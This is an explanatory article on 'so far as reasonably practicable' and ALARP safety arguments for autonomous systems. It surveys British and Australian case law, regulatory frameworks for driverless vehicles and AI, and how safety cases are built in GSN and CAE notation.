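# So-far-as-reasonably-practicable safety arguments for autonomous systems

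## What does "so far as is reasonably practicable" require?

"So far as is reasonably practicable", or SFAIRP, is the standard of safety that British and Australian law sets for people and companies whose work creates risk. These duty holders must take every safety measure open to them unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Judges and legislators developed the standard for coal mines and factories. Engineers have since begun to apply it to systems that run without human supervision, such as driverless cars, haul trucks at mines and AI agents that operate computers. They present their reasoning in a safety argument, which is a case that the risk is low enough and that no further measure was reasonably practicable. Most of the meaning of the phrase comes from court cases, and the most frequently quoted one concerns a rock fall.

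### The rock fall

Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery, was walking along an underground roadway when a mass of rock fell from the side and killed him. The cause was what miners call a glassy slant, a slippery surface that does not bind to the rock around it, and there was no sign of it on the face of the wall. His widow sued the National Coal Board, the public body that ran the mine. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a legal-advice charity's summary of the case, explains that the Coal Mines Act 1911 put an absolute duty on the owner to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. The owner could escape liability only by proving that it had not been reasonably practicable to prevent the breach.

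The Board answered that the sides had looked strong, and that if it had to line this roadway it would have to line every roadway in every mine, which it could not afford. The Court of Appeal rejected this in 1949, because only the roadways that needed support mattered, and timber already held up half the length of this one. Lord Justice Asquith wrote the passage that later courts and regulators have relied on. He held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble", and is excused only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them. The owner must make this computation before the accident, and the Board had not done so.

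Asquith's test deliberately favours safety, so an owner must still pay for a measure whose cost somewhat exceeds its benefit. A separate calculation is needed to decide how large the excess must be before the owner can lawfully refuse. Gilles (2002), in *The Emergence of Cost-Benefit Balancing in English Negligence Law*, found a similar preference in ordinary negligence cases, where English judges who weigh costs at all often demand a precaution unless its cost is disproportionately greater than the benefit. In a Commons debate, one speaker illustrated the word "practicable" with an older example from Mr Justice Maule (Hansard, 1954). If a man drops a shilling into deep water, some contrivance might bring it up again, but nobody would call that reasonably practicable for a shilling.

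Five years after Edwards, the House of Lords decided for the mine owner in a case that looks almost the same, Marshall v Gotham (1954). Lord Mance recounts it in the UK Supreme Court's *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011). A roof fall killed a miner, and the cause was again a hidden flaw, this time one that nobody knew how to detect in advance. The owner could have propped every roof, but Lord Reid held that the law did not require this because the danger was very rare and the props would have meant considerable trouble and expense, would have given nothing like complete protection, and might have created a false sense of security. Lord Keith would not accept the proportion between risk and sacrifice as the only measure of the duty, so the weighing was never quite a formula. Both cases were decided on fairly ordinary evidence about what a precaution would have cost and how well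 it would have worked, and a safety argument needs the same kind of evidence.

### The 1974 Act, and who has to prove what

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) is Britain's regulator of safety at work. Its policy document *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) traces the modern law to a committee under Lord Robens, which concluded in the early 1970s that adding ever more regulations and inspectors would not make work safe, and that the main responsibility had to lie with those who create the risks and those who work with them. Parliament turned this into the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. Section 2 obliges every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of employees, so far as is reasonably practicable. Section 3 extends the duty to people outside the firm whom its work may affect. As worded, this covers a pedestrian who crosses in front of a company's driverless van,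 although legislators have since begun to write separate laws for such vehicles. The duty is qualified because nobody can guarantee absolute safety, so no employer could fulfil an unqualified one.

*Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, Section 40* departs from the usual rule in criminal trials by requiring the accused to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than they did. In February 1975, a member of Parliament asked the government to move this burden back to the prosecution. The minister Harold Walker replied that defendants would already have considered which protective measures were practicable as part of their duty (Hansard, 1975). By this reasoning, employers who have done this will have the evidence, so those without it probably have not considered the measures. In *Davies v Health and Safety Executive* (2002), the Court of Appeal rejected a human-rights challenge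 to the rule. It held that the rule was compatible with the presumption of innocence, partly because duty holders have chosen to go into business and are in charge of it.

The prosecution still has to prove first that the employer exposed people to risk, and R v Chargot (2008) established that an injury at work will often be enough by itself to do so. CMS's *R v Chargot*, a law firm's note on the case, describes how Shaun Riley was driving a dumper truck on a construction site when it tipped over and buried him under its load of soil. There were no witnesses, and investigators never established the precise cause. The employers argued that the prosecution had to identify the particular acts or omissions that broke the law, but the House of Lords disagreed. Lord Hope reasoned that sections 2 and 3 require a result, which is that people are not exposed to risk, and leave the means to the employer.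 Once the prosecution proves that the employer did not achieve that result, the employer has to prove the defence in section 40 on the balance of probabilities. If nobody has been harmed yet, the prosecution must identify and prove a risk that is not trivial or fanciful.

The Court of Appeal applied this to an electric gate in *R v EGS Ltd* (2009). A nine-year-old boy leaned through a 160-millimetre gap between gate and pillar, pressed the exit button on the far side, and died when the gate opened and crushed him. An industry witness testified that fitters commonly put the button there. The trial judge stopped the case against the installer because he thought the risk had not been foreseeable. The appeal judges ordered the trial to resume because the prosecution did not have to prove that the risk was foreseeable, or even that the firm had caused the accident. Foreseeability can be relevant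 later, when the accused tries to show that it did enough. The Court of Appeal had already accepted this in the HTM case, according to CMS's *Health and Safety at Work Act*.

This division of the burden of proof is hard on a company whose machine learned its behaviour from data, because the company may be unable to explain the machine's errors. The prosecutor need not explain why the vehicle failed to stop, but the company must show that nothing more was reasonably practicable. Since Asquith put the computation before the accident, an explanation assembled afterwards will be weak, and a SFAIRP safety argument is in effect the section 40 defence written in advance.

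### The factors in Australian law

British judges built up the meaning of the phrase case by case. Australia's legislators wrote it down. Section 18 of the model Work Health and Safety Act, a template for the laws of the Commonwealth, the states and the territories, defines "reasonably practicable" as what can reasonably be done at a given time after weighing all relevant matters, including these:

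1. how likely the hazard or risk is to occur;
2. how much harm it might do;
3. what the duty holder knows, or ought reasonably to know, about it and about ways of dealing with it;
4. whether those ways are available and suitable;
5. after all of this, what they cost, and whether the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

Cost comes last in the list, and that order has legal force. According to Safe Work Australia's *How to Determine What Is Reasonably Practicable* (2013), a duty holder may consider cost only after working out how large the risk is and what could reduce it, and must subtract from it any savings, such as those from fewer injuries. A company cannot start with a budget and look for measures that fit. Section 17 also requires the duty holder to eliminate the risk if that is reasonably practicable, and otherwise to minimise it.

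Equipment is "available" if somebody sells it or if it can be manufactured, so the maker of a driverless truck cannot dismiss a better sensor just because no supplier lists one. A measure is "suitable" only if it works, is practical in the circumstances and does not introduce new and higher risks. The last condition matters for automated braking, because a vehicle that stops more readily for pedestrians may also stop for shadows and risk being hit by a lorry close behind. The list is not exhaustive, and the test is objective, based on what a reasonable person in the duty holder's position would have done. Australian ministers have asked for a review of the model laws, and Safe Work Australia published its *Best Practice Review discussion paper* (2025) as part of that review.

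### What the duty holder could have known

The third factor on that list is the hardest for a new technology, and Baker v Quantum is the leading British decision on it. Mrs Baker started work in a Nottinghamshire knitting factory in 1971, aged 15, and for 18 years worked in noise that averaged 85 decibels or slightly more over the working day. A government code of practice published in 1972 set the limit at 90 decibels. She lost some of her hearing and sued under section 29 of the Factories Act 1961, which required employers to make every workplace safe so far as was reasonably practicable.

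The Court of Appeal held that a place which damages hearing is unsafe, whatever people thought at the time. It added that anyone with modest mathematical skill could have worked out the risk using a method in a British Standard of July 1976, and it held the employer liable from January 1978. The UK Supreme Court reversed the decision by three votes to two. Lord Mance wrote, "There is no such thing as an unchanging concept of safety." Courts must judge safety by the general knowledge and standards of the time, and an ordinary employer who followed the official code in those years had not broken the law.

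That is a generous reading, because the figures were in print and an employer who had done Asquith's computation would have found the risk. Two of the five judges would have held the employers to it. The court did expect more of employers who knew more. Two larger companies in the same litigation, Meridian and Pretty Polly, had understood the danger by the beginning of 1983, and the court fixed their breach of duty from the beginning of 1985, five years earlier than for employers with average knowledge. A company that develops a driverless vehicle seldom has a settled code of practice to rely on and normally knows more about its own system than anyone outside does, so its position seems closer to Pretty Polly's than to that of Mrs Baker's employer.

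English judges have interpreted parts of this law differently. In Chargot, Lord Hope described a material risk as one "which any reasonable person would appreciate and take steps to guard against". The judges in the gate case treated those words as a practical aid and refused to make them part of what the prosecution must prove. Two years later, Lord Mance quoted the same words to support the view that safety is relative. He also doubted whether courts should require a "substantial disproportion" at all, since the statute contains only the words "reasonably practicable", though the decision did not depend on this remark. The question hardly arises in Australia, because gross disproportion is in the text of section 18.

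### ALARP and the three regions of risk

Engineers more often speak of ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". SFAIRP is a duty a person owes, and ALARP describes a risk once that person has met the duty. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites and since withdrawn, stated that the two call for the same tests. Most practitioners use the terms interchangeably, though some engineers in Australia hold that they are different legal tests.

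In *MISRA publishes Guidelines for Automotive Safety Arguments*, a reply on an engineers' mailing list, Thomas (2019) gives HSE's explanation of how to decide whether a safety measure is reasonably practicable. The duty holder starts by presuming that it will adopt the measure, and needs a reason not to. Spending £1 million to spare five staff bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, while spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously proportionate. HSE offers no simple formula for cases between these extremes and asks for judgment.

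Weighing costs alone sets no upper limit on risk. If every measure against a terrible risk were expensive enough, the duty holder could refuse them all and carry on. HSE closes this gap with its tolerability framework, which it developed for nuclear power stations and then extended to other work. The framework divides risk into three regions, measured by an individual's chance of being killed in a year.

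| Region | Workers | Public | What the duty holder must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | above 1 in 1,000 | above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk almost regardless of cost, or stop |
| Tolerable if ALARP | between the limits | between the limits | Show, for this particular case, that the risk is ALARP |
| Broadly acceptable | below 1 in a million | below 1 in a million | Usually, follow up-to-date codes and good practice |

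A "tolerable" risk is one that society will live with for the sake of some benefit, in the confidence that someone is controlling it properly, which is different from an "acceptable" risk. The upper boundary, the tolerability limit, rests on the idea that every individual has a right to a certain level of protection, whatever others gain from the activity. HSE treats all these figures as guidelines. It proposed a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once, under which an event that kills 50 or more at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds one in 5,000 per year. It warned against applying that figure to very different kinds of risk.

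HSE says the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the annual death rate was about 1 in 21,000 for construction workers and 1 in 14,600 in mining and quarrying, both far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. Public concern often decides the matter instead. Gas killed about 1 person in 1.5 million each year, which is a broadly acceptable risk, but HSE still enforced hard against landlords who skipped safety checks because people were angry. The same could easily happen with driverless vehicles if their average risk is low but one of them causes a death that the public will not forgive.

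The table is also easy to misread. The legal duty applies in all three regions, so a company that discovers a cheap and effective measure must take it even when the risk is already below one in a million. Similarly, a risk in the middle region is not automatically ALARP. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues argue in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that industry gets the targets wrong. But HSE still publishes the framework, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) treats the tolerability of risk as central to its own decisions.

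### The basic terms, on a driverless shuttle

Suppose a company wants to run a small driverless shuttle bus between a railway station and a hospital. The shuttle is an *autonomous system* if it makes decisions that affect safety without a human supervising it at the time. It is not autonomous in this sense during trials, when an attendant on board watches the road and keeps a hand near the stop button. It becomes autonomous once it runs without the attendant, even if the software is the same.

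The shuttle's *operational design domain* is the set of conditions the company designed it for: this route, at up to 20 miles per hour, in daylight, with no more than light rain. In fog, the shuttle is outside this domain and should bring itself to a *minimal risk condition*, for instance by pulling in at the kerb and stopping. Evidence gathered in sunny weather does little to support a safety argument about fog.

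A *hazard* is a condition or behaviour of the system that could lead to harm. For example, the shuttle might fail to detect a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van. *Risk* is the chance that somebody suffers harm from the hazard, combined with how bad the harm would be. The hazard is the same at any hour, but the risk is much greater when the pavement is full of hospital visitors. HSE expects duty holders to deal only with hazards that are a reasonably foreseeable cause of harm, though an unlikely event may still count if its consequences would be grave enough. A pedestrian stepping out from behind a van is clearly foreseeable. It is much less clear what counts as foreseeable when the failure lies in how a trained network classifies an unusual wheelchair.

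Say the company fits a second sensor and makes the shuttle slow to walking pace beside parked vehicles. The *residual risk* is the risk that remains, perhaps that of hitting a child who runs out too late for any vehicle to stop. The company records the hazard, the two measures and the residual risk in its *hazard log*. It then has to consider further measures, such as moving the route to a street without parking, and have a defensible reason for each one it rejects.

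The *safety case* combines all of this into a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. For the shuttle, the main claim might be that it can carry passengers on this route, in these conditions, with no attendant, and that its risks are ALARP. Test results, analyses and the hazard log support the claim. In some high-hazard industries, the operator must submit a safety case to HSE so that the regulator can see whether the operator understands its hazards and how to control them.

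## Which laws apply the test to autonomous systems, and what do others require instead?

Australia plans to write the SFAIRP duty into a law specifically for driverless vehicles. The National Transport Commission's *Automated vehicle safety reforms* (2024) explains that present road laws assume every vehicle has a human driver, so they could make a passenger liable for a crash that software caused. Transport ministers agreed in 2018 that a company must be responsible for each automated driving system (the sensors, computers and software that drive the vehicle). Under the planned Automated Vehicle Safety Law, this company would have to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that the system operates safely for as long as it is on the road. Legislators elsewhere have mostly chosen other standards, and a company whose vehicle meets some of those can still breach the Australian duty.

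### The planned Australian duty

The National Transport Commission, which develops transport reforms for Australia's governments, makes the case for SFAIRP in its policy paper *A national in-service safety law for automated vehicles* (2021). If the safety duty were unqualified, a company would commit an offence every time it failed to eliminate a risk, however hard it had tried. A fleet that drives millions of kilometres will sometimes hit something, so every operator would eventually commit an offence.

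The Commission wanted a general duty rather than a list of technical rules because rules cover only the risks foreseen when they were written, while a general duty also covers risks that emerge later. The duty also leaves the work of finding and reducing risks to the company, which probably has the expertise. Australia already regulates railways, commercial vessels, taxis and heavy vehicles this way. The comparison is fair but limited, because railway engineers have had well over a century of accidents to learn from, and developers of driving systems that learned from data have had very little such experience.

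A general duty also changes as technology and knowledge advance. Under the 2021 plan, the company would submit evidence against a set of safety criteria, in effect a safety case, before putting a system on the market. The Commission insisted that nobody should treat this document as the standard for later years, because it describes the system at one moment. If a much better pedestrian detector came on the market three years later, the company would have to consider fitting it to vehicles already in use. It would also have to deal with foreseeable misuse by others, for example by stopping a car from driving itself when the owner has skipped maintenance or a software update.

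Because "ensure safety" is vague as an instruction, the Commission proposed twelve supporting duties. Eight of them carry the same SFAIRP qualification. The company would have to:

- develop, use and maintain systems for carrying out the general duty;
- install upgrades safely;
- keep the software free of risks to users;
- educate users and others;
- prevent the driving system from operating when the company knows it is unsafe;
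- ensure that it can comply with traffic law;
- guard against interference by third parties;
- keep its safety standards up to date.

The other four have no such qualification. The company must tell the regulator and users about systemic safety problems, record the relevant data, have the resources and processes to manage known and foreseeable risks, and make itself accountable, for instance through external audits. Presumably this is because any competent company can do these things, so cost would not excuse a failure to do them.

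A company would have to stop a system it knows to be unsafe only so far as is reasonably practicable. That limit seems sensible, because switching off several thousand vehicles at once, some of them on motorways, could be more dangerous than letting them finish their journeys. The duty about software is more worrying because it mentions only "users". The motoring club RACQ suggested that the term should include road users outside the vehicle. The Commission replied that the law would define the term, and that the general duty already protects everyone on the road.

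Senior managers would have a personal duty to exercise due diligence. Many of them would work for the local branch of a foreign manufacturer and have little influence over the design, so the Commission recommended a defence for managers who reasonably relied on information from others. Queensland's transport department opposed this because it might discourage managers from using the influence they had, and another government agency feared that parent companies would exploit the defence to avoid responsibility. The safety argument is also affected, because the local company would owe the duty but the engineers who know which measures the developer considered and rejected would be overseas.

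Ministers settled the framework in 2022, but none of it is law yet. In its briefing *Insights on autonomous vehicles in Australia* (April 2025), the law firm HSF Kramer expected implementation in 2026. In late 2026 the Australian Department of Infrastructure was still developing the law, and automated vehicles could not lawfully operate on public roads outside trials. Tesla told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the expected date was now 2029, according to Information Age's *Tesla wants Australian robotaxi trials in 2027* (2026). The company complained of "uncertain timelines" and asked the government to bring the law forward to 2027, which it said would save hundreds of lives. That estimate comes from an industry association's modelling, and Tesla wants to sell the vehicles, but delay would lead to more deaths if the vehicles are safer than the drivers they would replace.

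### Mines, algorithms at work and military systems

Existing workplace safety law already applies SFAIRP to autonomous machines. Mining companies have run driverless haul trucks in Western Australia since 2008, and the state's version of the model Work Health and Safety Act now covers its mines. The mine operator owes the duty to its workers and to anyone else its work may endanger. The Act also places duties on whoever designs, manufactures, imports or supplies the truck, so the manufacturer needs a safety argument separate from the operator's.

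The safety argument for an autonomous haul truck is in one respect easier to make than the one for an autonomous taxi, because the mine operator controls who enters the site. The operator can close a haul road to people and crewed vehicles, which eliminates the hazard of a collision with them. The model Act puts elimination first, so the operator has to justify every water cart and maintenance vehicle that still shares a road with the trucks before discussing how well the trucks detect them. A taxi company cannot clear the streets of pedestrians, so it has to rely much more on detection.

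New South Wales has gone further and named AI in its workplace safety law. The NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026) defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform", which seems wide enough to include both a driverless truck and the software that dispatches it. Businesses must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that their use of such systems does not put workers' health and safety at risk. A separate section applies the same duty to systems that allocate work. It requires the business to consider whether the allocation creates any of four risks:

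- excessive or unreasonable workloads;
- excessive or unreasonable metrics for tracking performance;
- excessive or unreasonable monitoring or surveillance;
- unlawful discrimination.

The duty to consider these risks has no SFAIRP qualification. A business may conclude that it can do nothing more about a very demanding delivery schedule, but it has no lawful excuse for failing to consider the risks.

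It is debatable how much the amendment changes. SafeWork NSW, the state's workplace regulator, says in *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines* that the first of these provisions clarifies a duty employers already had. The bigger change may be the power the amendment gives to union officials with entry permits. If they suspect a breach, they will be able to require the business to help them inspect the system, after giving at least 48 hours' notice. Someone outside the company could then test its reasoning before an accident.

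The amendment became law on 18 February 2026, but only the provisions for preparing guidelines and reviewing the law took effect immediately, according to SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*. As of mid-2026, the main duties had no start date, which must be at least a month after the regulator publishes its guidelines. Similar rules may follow in the rest of the country. A national safety review published in October proposed new protections for workers against AI, according to ACTU's *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026), a statement from Australia's union federation. If the model laws come to cover the same matters, the New South Wales minister must review the state's version.

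Britain's Ministry of Defence applies the test mainly through its contracts. Defence Standard 00-56 requires contractors to produce a safety case showing that risks are ALARP. The standard applies to ships, aircraft, vehicles and software, so it covers the supplier of an uncrewed aircraft even though Parliament has passed no special law for such machines. Contracts matter more here than in civilian work because the ministry is part of the Crown, which must comply with the Health and Safety at Work Act but cannot be prosecuted under it. Engineers in other industries have borrowed heavily from the standard, and the usual definition of a safety case follows its wording closely.

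### The careful and competent driver

Britain has chosen a different standard for driverless vehicles on public roads. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the transport secretary to authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally. To judge whether it is safe, the secretary must have particular regard to a Statement of Safety Principles. Under the Act, these principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without these vehicles.

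The government consulted on a draft in June 2026. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) traces the standard to three options offered by the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who replied wanted the vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but agreed on little else. In a later consultation, 56% supported "competent and careful" and 39% opposed it. Some opponents thought it too low for a machine that does not get tired or drunk, and others doubted that vehicles could reach it.

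The draft sets the minimum at the level of the careful and competent driver, although the Act would have allowed a higher one. The department argues that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, and that a stricter British rule would go beyond international requirements and delay vehicles that could save lives. It also points out that careful and competent drivers are better than average, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or exhausted. The department rejected a numerical target, partly because early fleets will be too small to show whether they have met it.

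Instead, the draft describes how such a driver behaves. Its ten principles include obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather, behaving predictably, and staying within the limits of the vehicle's design. This resembles a driving test, and the agency that runs Britain's driving tests has helped develop behavioural competencies for automated vehicles. The approach has a practical advantage over SFAIRP because an assessor can directly observe how a vehicle behaves, for example at a zebra crossing, but not whether a company has considered every reasonable measure.

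Its weakness is that the developer can stop improving safety once the vehicle meets the benchmark. One principle comes close to SFAIRP, since it requires vehicles to improve road safety for all and to seek to minimise risk to occupants and other road users. But it describes how the vehicle behaves on the road, and the draft contains no test of whether the developer could cheaply have built a safer one. Regulators could raise the standard later, or use their powers over vehicles in service, but the benchmark itself does not require the developer to keep looking for improvements.

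The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) state that authorisation cannot begin until the Statement of Safety Principles takes effect. According to the department's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*, the government plans to have the detailed regulations ready by the second half of 2027. The new Act does not repeal the Health and Safety at Work Act, so a company that runs driverless vans may still owe pedestrians the SFAIRP duty and would be unwise to treat authorisation as a complete defence.

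### Unreasonable risk and technical feasibility

In June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle regulation approved the international rules that the department wanted to match. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* lists Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States among the markets that endorsed them. The article reports that the regulation was expected to take effect within about a month, whereas the British consultation gave an expected date of early 2027.

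UN News (2026) reported that manufacturers must show that their driving system poses no unreasonable risk. They must present a safety case, run an audited safety management system, show that their simulations and other test environments are credible, and monitor how vehicles perform after sale. The companion rules for countries such as the United States also rely on a safety case and do not prescribe a single performance figure, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) by the law firm Sidley.

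Absence of unreasonable risk was already the usual criterion in automotive engineering. ISO 26262, the standard for electronic faults in cars, calls a risk unreasonable if society's moral concepts would make it unacceptable in the context, which leaves a great deal to judgment. The UN regulation narrows the criterion somewhat, since its general aim is a level of safety at least equal to that of a "competent and careful human driver". A manufacturer could therefore argue that a risk is reasonable because a good driver would pose the same risk. A critic could answer that society does not accept even a small risk if the manufacturer could have removed it at little cost. On the critic's reading, the criterion begins to resemble SFAIRP, but it does not require the manufacturer to prove gross disproportion.

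Australia intends to use both standards. Its transport department is preparing a national vehicle standard that will adopt the UN regulation and govern the design of driving systems. The SFAIRP duty would then apply to the company throughout the system's life. Approval under the UN rules would help show that the company had done a good deal, but it could not show that the company had done everything reasonably practicable.

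The EU's AI Act appears stricter than any of these. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to eliminate or reduce the risks they identify "in as far as technically feasible" through adequate design and development. Any remaining risk must also be acceptable. The article contains no comparison with cost. Read literally, it comes close to the standard of what is physically possible, which Lord Justice Asquith contrasted with the reasonably practicable in 1949. But the requirement covers only risks that a provider may "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design or technical information, and a court could interpret that word, or "adequate", as allowing cost to be weighed against risk. Until courts have decided cases, it is hard to know how much stricter the standard is.

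The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Driverless cars are almost entirely outside these duties because the EU regulates them through its vehicle approval rules. The wording matters more for other autonomous systems, including some AI agents that make decisions about people.

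### Positive risk balance

A simpler criterion requires the system to cause less harm overall than the human activity it replaces. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving adopted this "positive balance of risks" in 2017 as a condition for licensing automated vehicles, and the second aim of the British Act applies much the same idea to the roads as a whole. The argument for it is strong, because if driverless vehicles would kill 800 people a year where human drivers now kill 1,000, a regulator who delays them for further improvements allows 200 more deaths each year.

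But a total can hide a change in who is harmed. Suppose the vehicles save 300 drunk drivers and their passengers but kill 100 more cyclists. The balance is still positive, but the cyclists have good reason to object. To prevent this, the British draft says vehicles should avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to one group of road users. The "absence of unreasonable risk" criterion can also address the problem, because an assessor may find a particular danger unacceptable, such as a failure to recognise wheelchairs, even when the overall record is excellent.

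The total also depends on which drivers the system is compared with. Beating all drivers, including drunk ones in old cars, is much easier than beating sober drivers in new cars on the same streets. A good total also gives the company no reason to remove a danger it could easily remove. The German commission seems to have recognised this, since it was prepared to accept only residual risks that technology could not avoid.

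### One missing camera

An invented example shows how much the standards can differ. A company runs 100,000 driverless taxis, which kill six people a year. On the same routes, average human drivers would kill 15 and careful and competent drivers would kill 10. A heat-sensing camera would help the taxis detect pedestrians in the dark and prevent two of the six deaths. It costs £50 per vehicle, including installation, and lasts five years, but the company decides not to fit it.

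| Standard | Main test | Result without the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | Less harm than the driving it replaces | Pass: 6 deaths against 15 |
| British draft statement | At least as safe as careful and competent drivers | Probably pass: 6 deaths against 10 |
| UN regulation | No unreasonable risk | Probably pass, but open to dispute |
| EU AI Act wording, if it applied | Reduce risk as far as technically feasible | Fail: the camera exists and works |
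| SFAIRP or ALARP | Take every measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate | Fail |

The SFAIRP result follows from comparing costs and benefits. Equipping the fleet costs £5 million, or £1 million a year over five years, which comes to £500,000 for each death prevented. The British government values preventing a death at more than £2 million when it appraises road schemes, so the camera is worth fitting even without the law's added bias towards safety. The company cannot defend itself by saying that its taxis are already safer than human drivers, because the duty concerns what it could still do. False alarms from the camera might give it a defence, but it would need evidence that they created new dangers.

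The two "probable" passes depend on details missing from the totals. British assessors would examine how the taxis behave, and a taxi that is often slow to notice pedestrians at night might fail the hazards principle whatever its yearly record. If most of the six victims were pedestrians, and human drivers would have killed fewer pedestrians on those streets, the company would also struggle to meet the principle that protects each group of road users. Under the UN regulation, the result would depend largely on whether the assessor regarded a death that £50 of equipment could have prevented as a reasonable risk.

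The AI Act and SFAIRP lead to the same result here, but to different results if the equipment is expensive. Suppose a £4,000 sensor, also with a five-year life, would prevent one further death every ten years. The company would spend £80 million a year to fit it across the fleet, or £800 million for each death prevented. It could lawfully refuse under SFAIRP, but not under a literal reading of the AI Act, because the sensor is technically feasible.

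SFAIRP is not always the more demanding test, though. A worse fleet might kill 20 people a year and have no affordable improvement left. It would fail both human benchmarks. Replacing the automation with drivers would save about five lives a year, but at £30,000 per taxi the wages would come to £3 billion, or £600 million for each life saved. On cost alone that is grossly disproportionate. HSE's tolerability limit for the public would not stop the fleet either, because the limit is a death risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, and the risk of dying on Britain's roads is only about 1 in 40,000. A regulator would probably reply that the safety of ordinary driving is already a minimum, and that no company may fall below it on grounds of cost. The Australian plan would deal with the problem more directly, because such a fleet ought to fail the UN regulation before the SFAIRP duty applied.

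## How is the safety argument built?

The taxi company failed the SFAIRP test because it had no good reason to reject one cheap measure, the heat-sensing camera. For each hazard it knows about, a duty holder needs a good reason for every measure it rejects. Those reasons are no use if it has wrongly described its vehicles or the streets they use. The full argument has six claims.

| Claim | Mainly about | Typical evidence |
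|---|---|---|
| 1. The description of the system and its operating conditions is correct | The world | Design documents checked against the machine as built; site surveys |
| 2. The duty holder has identified the hazards | Both | Structured hazard studies, accident records, simulations |
| 3. For each hazard, it has identified the possible measures | Diligence | Lists of options, reviews by people who know the technology |
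| 4. It has adopted every measure or shown that the cost is grossly disproportionate | Diligence | A record of each decision, with costs and benefits |
| 5. The residual risk is below the tolerability limit | The world | Risk estimates from tests and operating data |
| 6. All this will stay true in service | The world | Maintenance records, incident reports, checks on every change |

*Constructing a Legally Sound Demonstration of ALARP* (Miller, 2019) gives a longer, eleven-point version, written mainly for chemical and offshore plants. It makes mostly the same points but leaves out claim 5, because British safety legislation never mentions a "tolerable" level of risk. That limit comes from HSE's tolerability framework.

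### Safe machines and diligent companies

Claims about the world are true or false regardless of how hard the company has worked. A claim about diligence concerns what the company looked for and decided, which a court would compare with what a reasonable company would have done. The claim about hazards is difficult because it is both kinds of claim. Taken literally, it means the list of hazards is complete, which nobody can check by reading the list. The law requires the company to identify only reasonably foreseeable hazards, so a court would consider how well the company searched for them.

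Developers and operators can easily offer evidence of diligence to support a claim about how a system behaves. A mine can show that qualified engineers held six review meetings about its trucks, but the trucks may still fail to detect a man in a grey jacket. In *Policy and guidance on reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable*, the regulator HSE tells its inspectors that a good management system can give them confidence in a design, but that judging the design is a separate task.

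*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) recommends presenting the risk, confidence and operational arguments separately. The risk argument contains only claims about the system that bear directly on how a hazard arises or how the design controls it. The confidence argument explains why the evidence should be trusted, for instance because competent people ran the tests. The operational argument covers what must happen in use, such as maintenance. Many safety cases mix the three, which makes the risk argument hard to find.

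### Two notations and a haul truck

A safety case may contain hundreds of claims, so engineers usually draw the argument as a diagram. The most common notation is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). A *goal* is a claim, a *strategy* is a way of dividing it into smaller claims, *context* defines the terms, and a *solution* is a piece of evidence. Engineers state a goal, define its terms, choose a strategy and write the subgoals, then repeat this until evidence can support each remaining goal directly.

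Here is one branch for an invented mine, where a driverless haul truck might strike a worker on foot:

- Goal: the risk of a truck striking a worker on foot is ALARP.
- Context: the north pit, its current road map, and loaded trucks travelling at up to 40 km/h in any weather.
- Strategy: consider each way in which a person could end up in front of a moving truck.
  - Subgoal: no job requires anyone to walk on the haul road while trucks are running. Solution: a list of jobs, showing where and when people now do them.
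  - Subgoal: nobody can walk onto the road without stopping the trucks. Solution: inspections of the fence and tests of gates that halt the trucks when they open.
  - Subgoal: if somebody gets in anyway, the truck detects them and stops in time. Solution: detection trials and brake tests.
  - Subgoal: the mine has adopted every other measure it identified, or has shown gross disproportion. Solution: the record of rejected measures.

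The subgoal about stopping in time depends on the truck's stopping distance, which is *vt* + *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is the speed, *t* the reaction time and *a* the deceleration. At 40 km/h, with half a second to react and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the truck stops in about 36 metres. If wet clay halves the deceleration, it needs 67 metres. Suppose the trials show dependable detection out to 50 metres. The subgoal then holds on a dry road but fails on a wet one, and the argument's context includes any weather. The mine could cut the wet-weather speed to 30 km/h, which reduces the distance to 39 metres, or buy a better sensor. The best reason to write the argument early is that it can lead to changes like these in how the mine runs its trucks.

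Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) has fewer kinds of element. Evidence supports claims, and an argument explains why it does. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) use a stricter form of it that allows only five kinds of step:

- dividing a claim into parts;
- replacing it with a claim about something equivalent;
- making a vague term precise;
- calculating or proving a value;
- attaching evidence.

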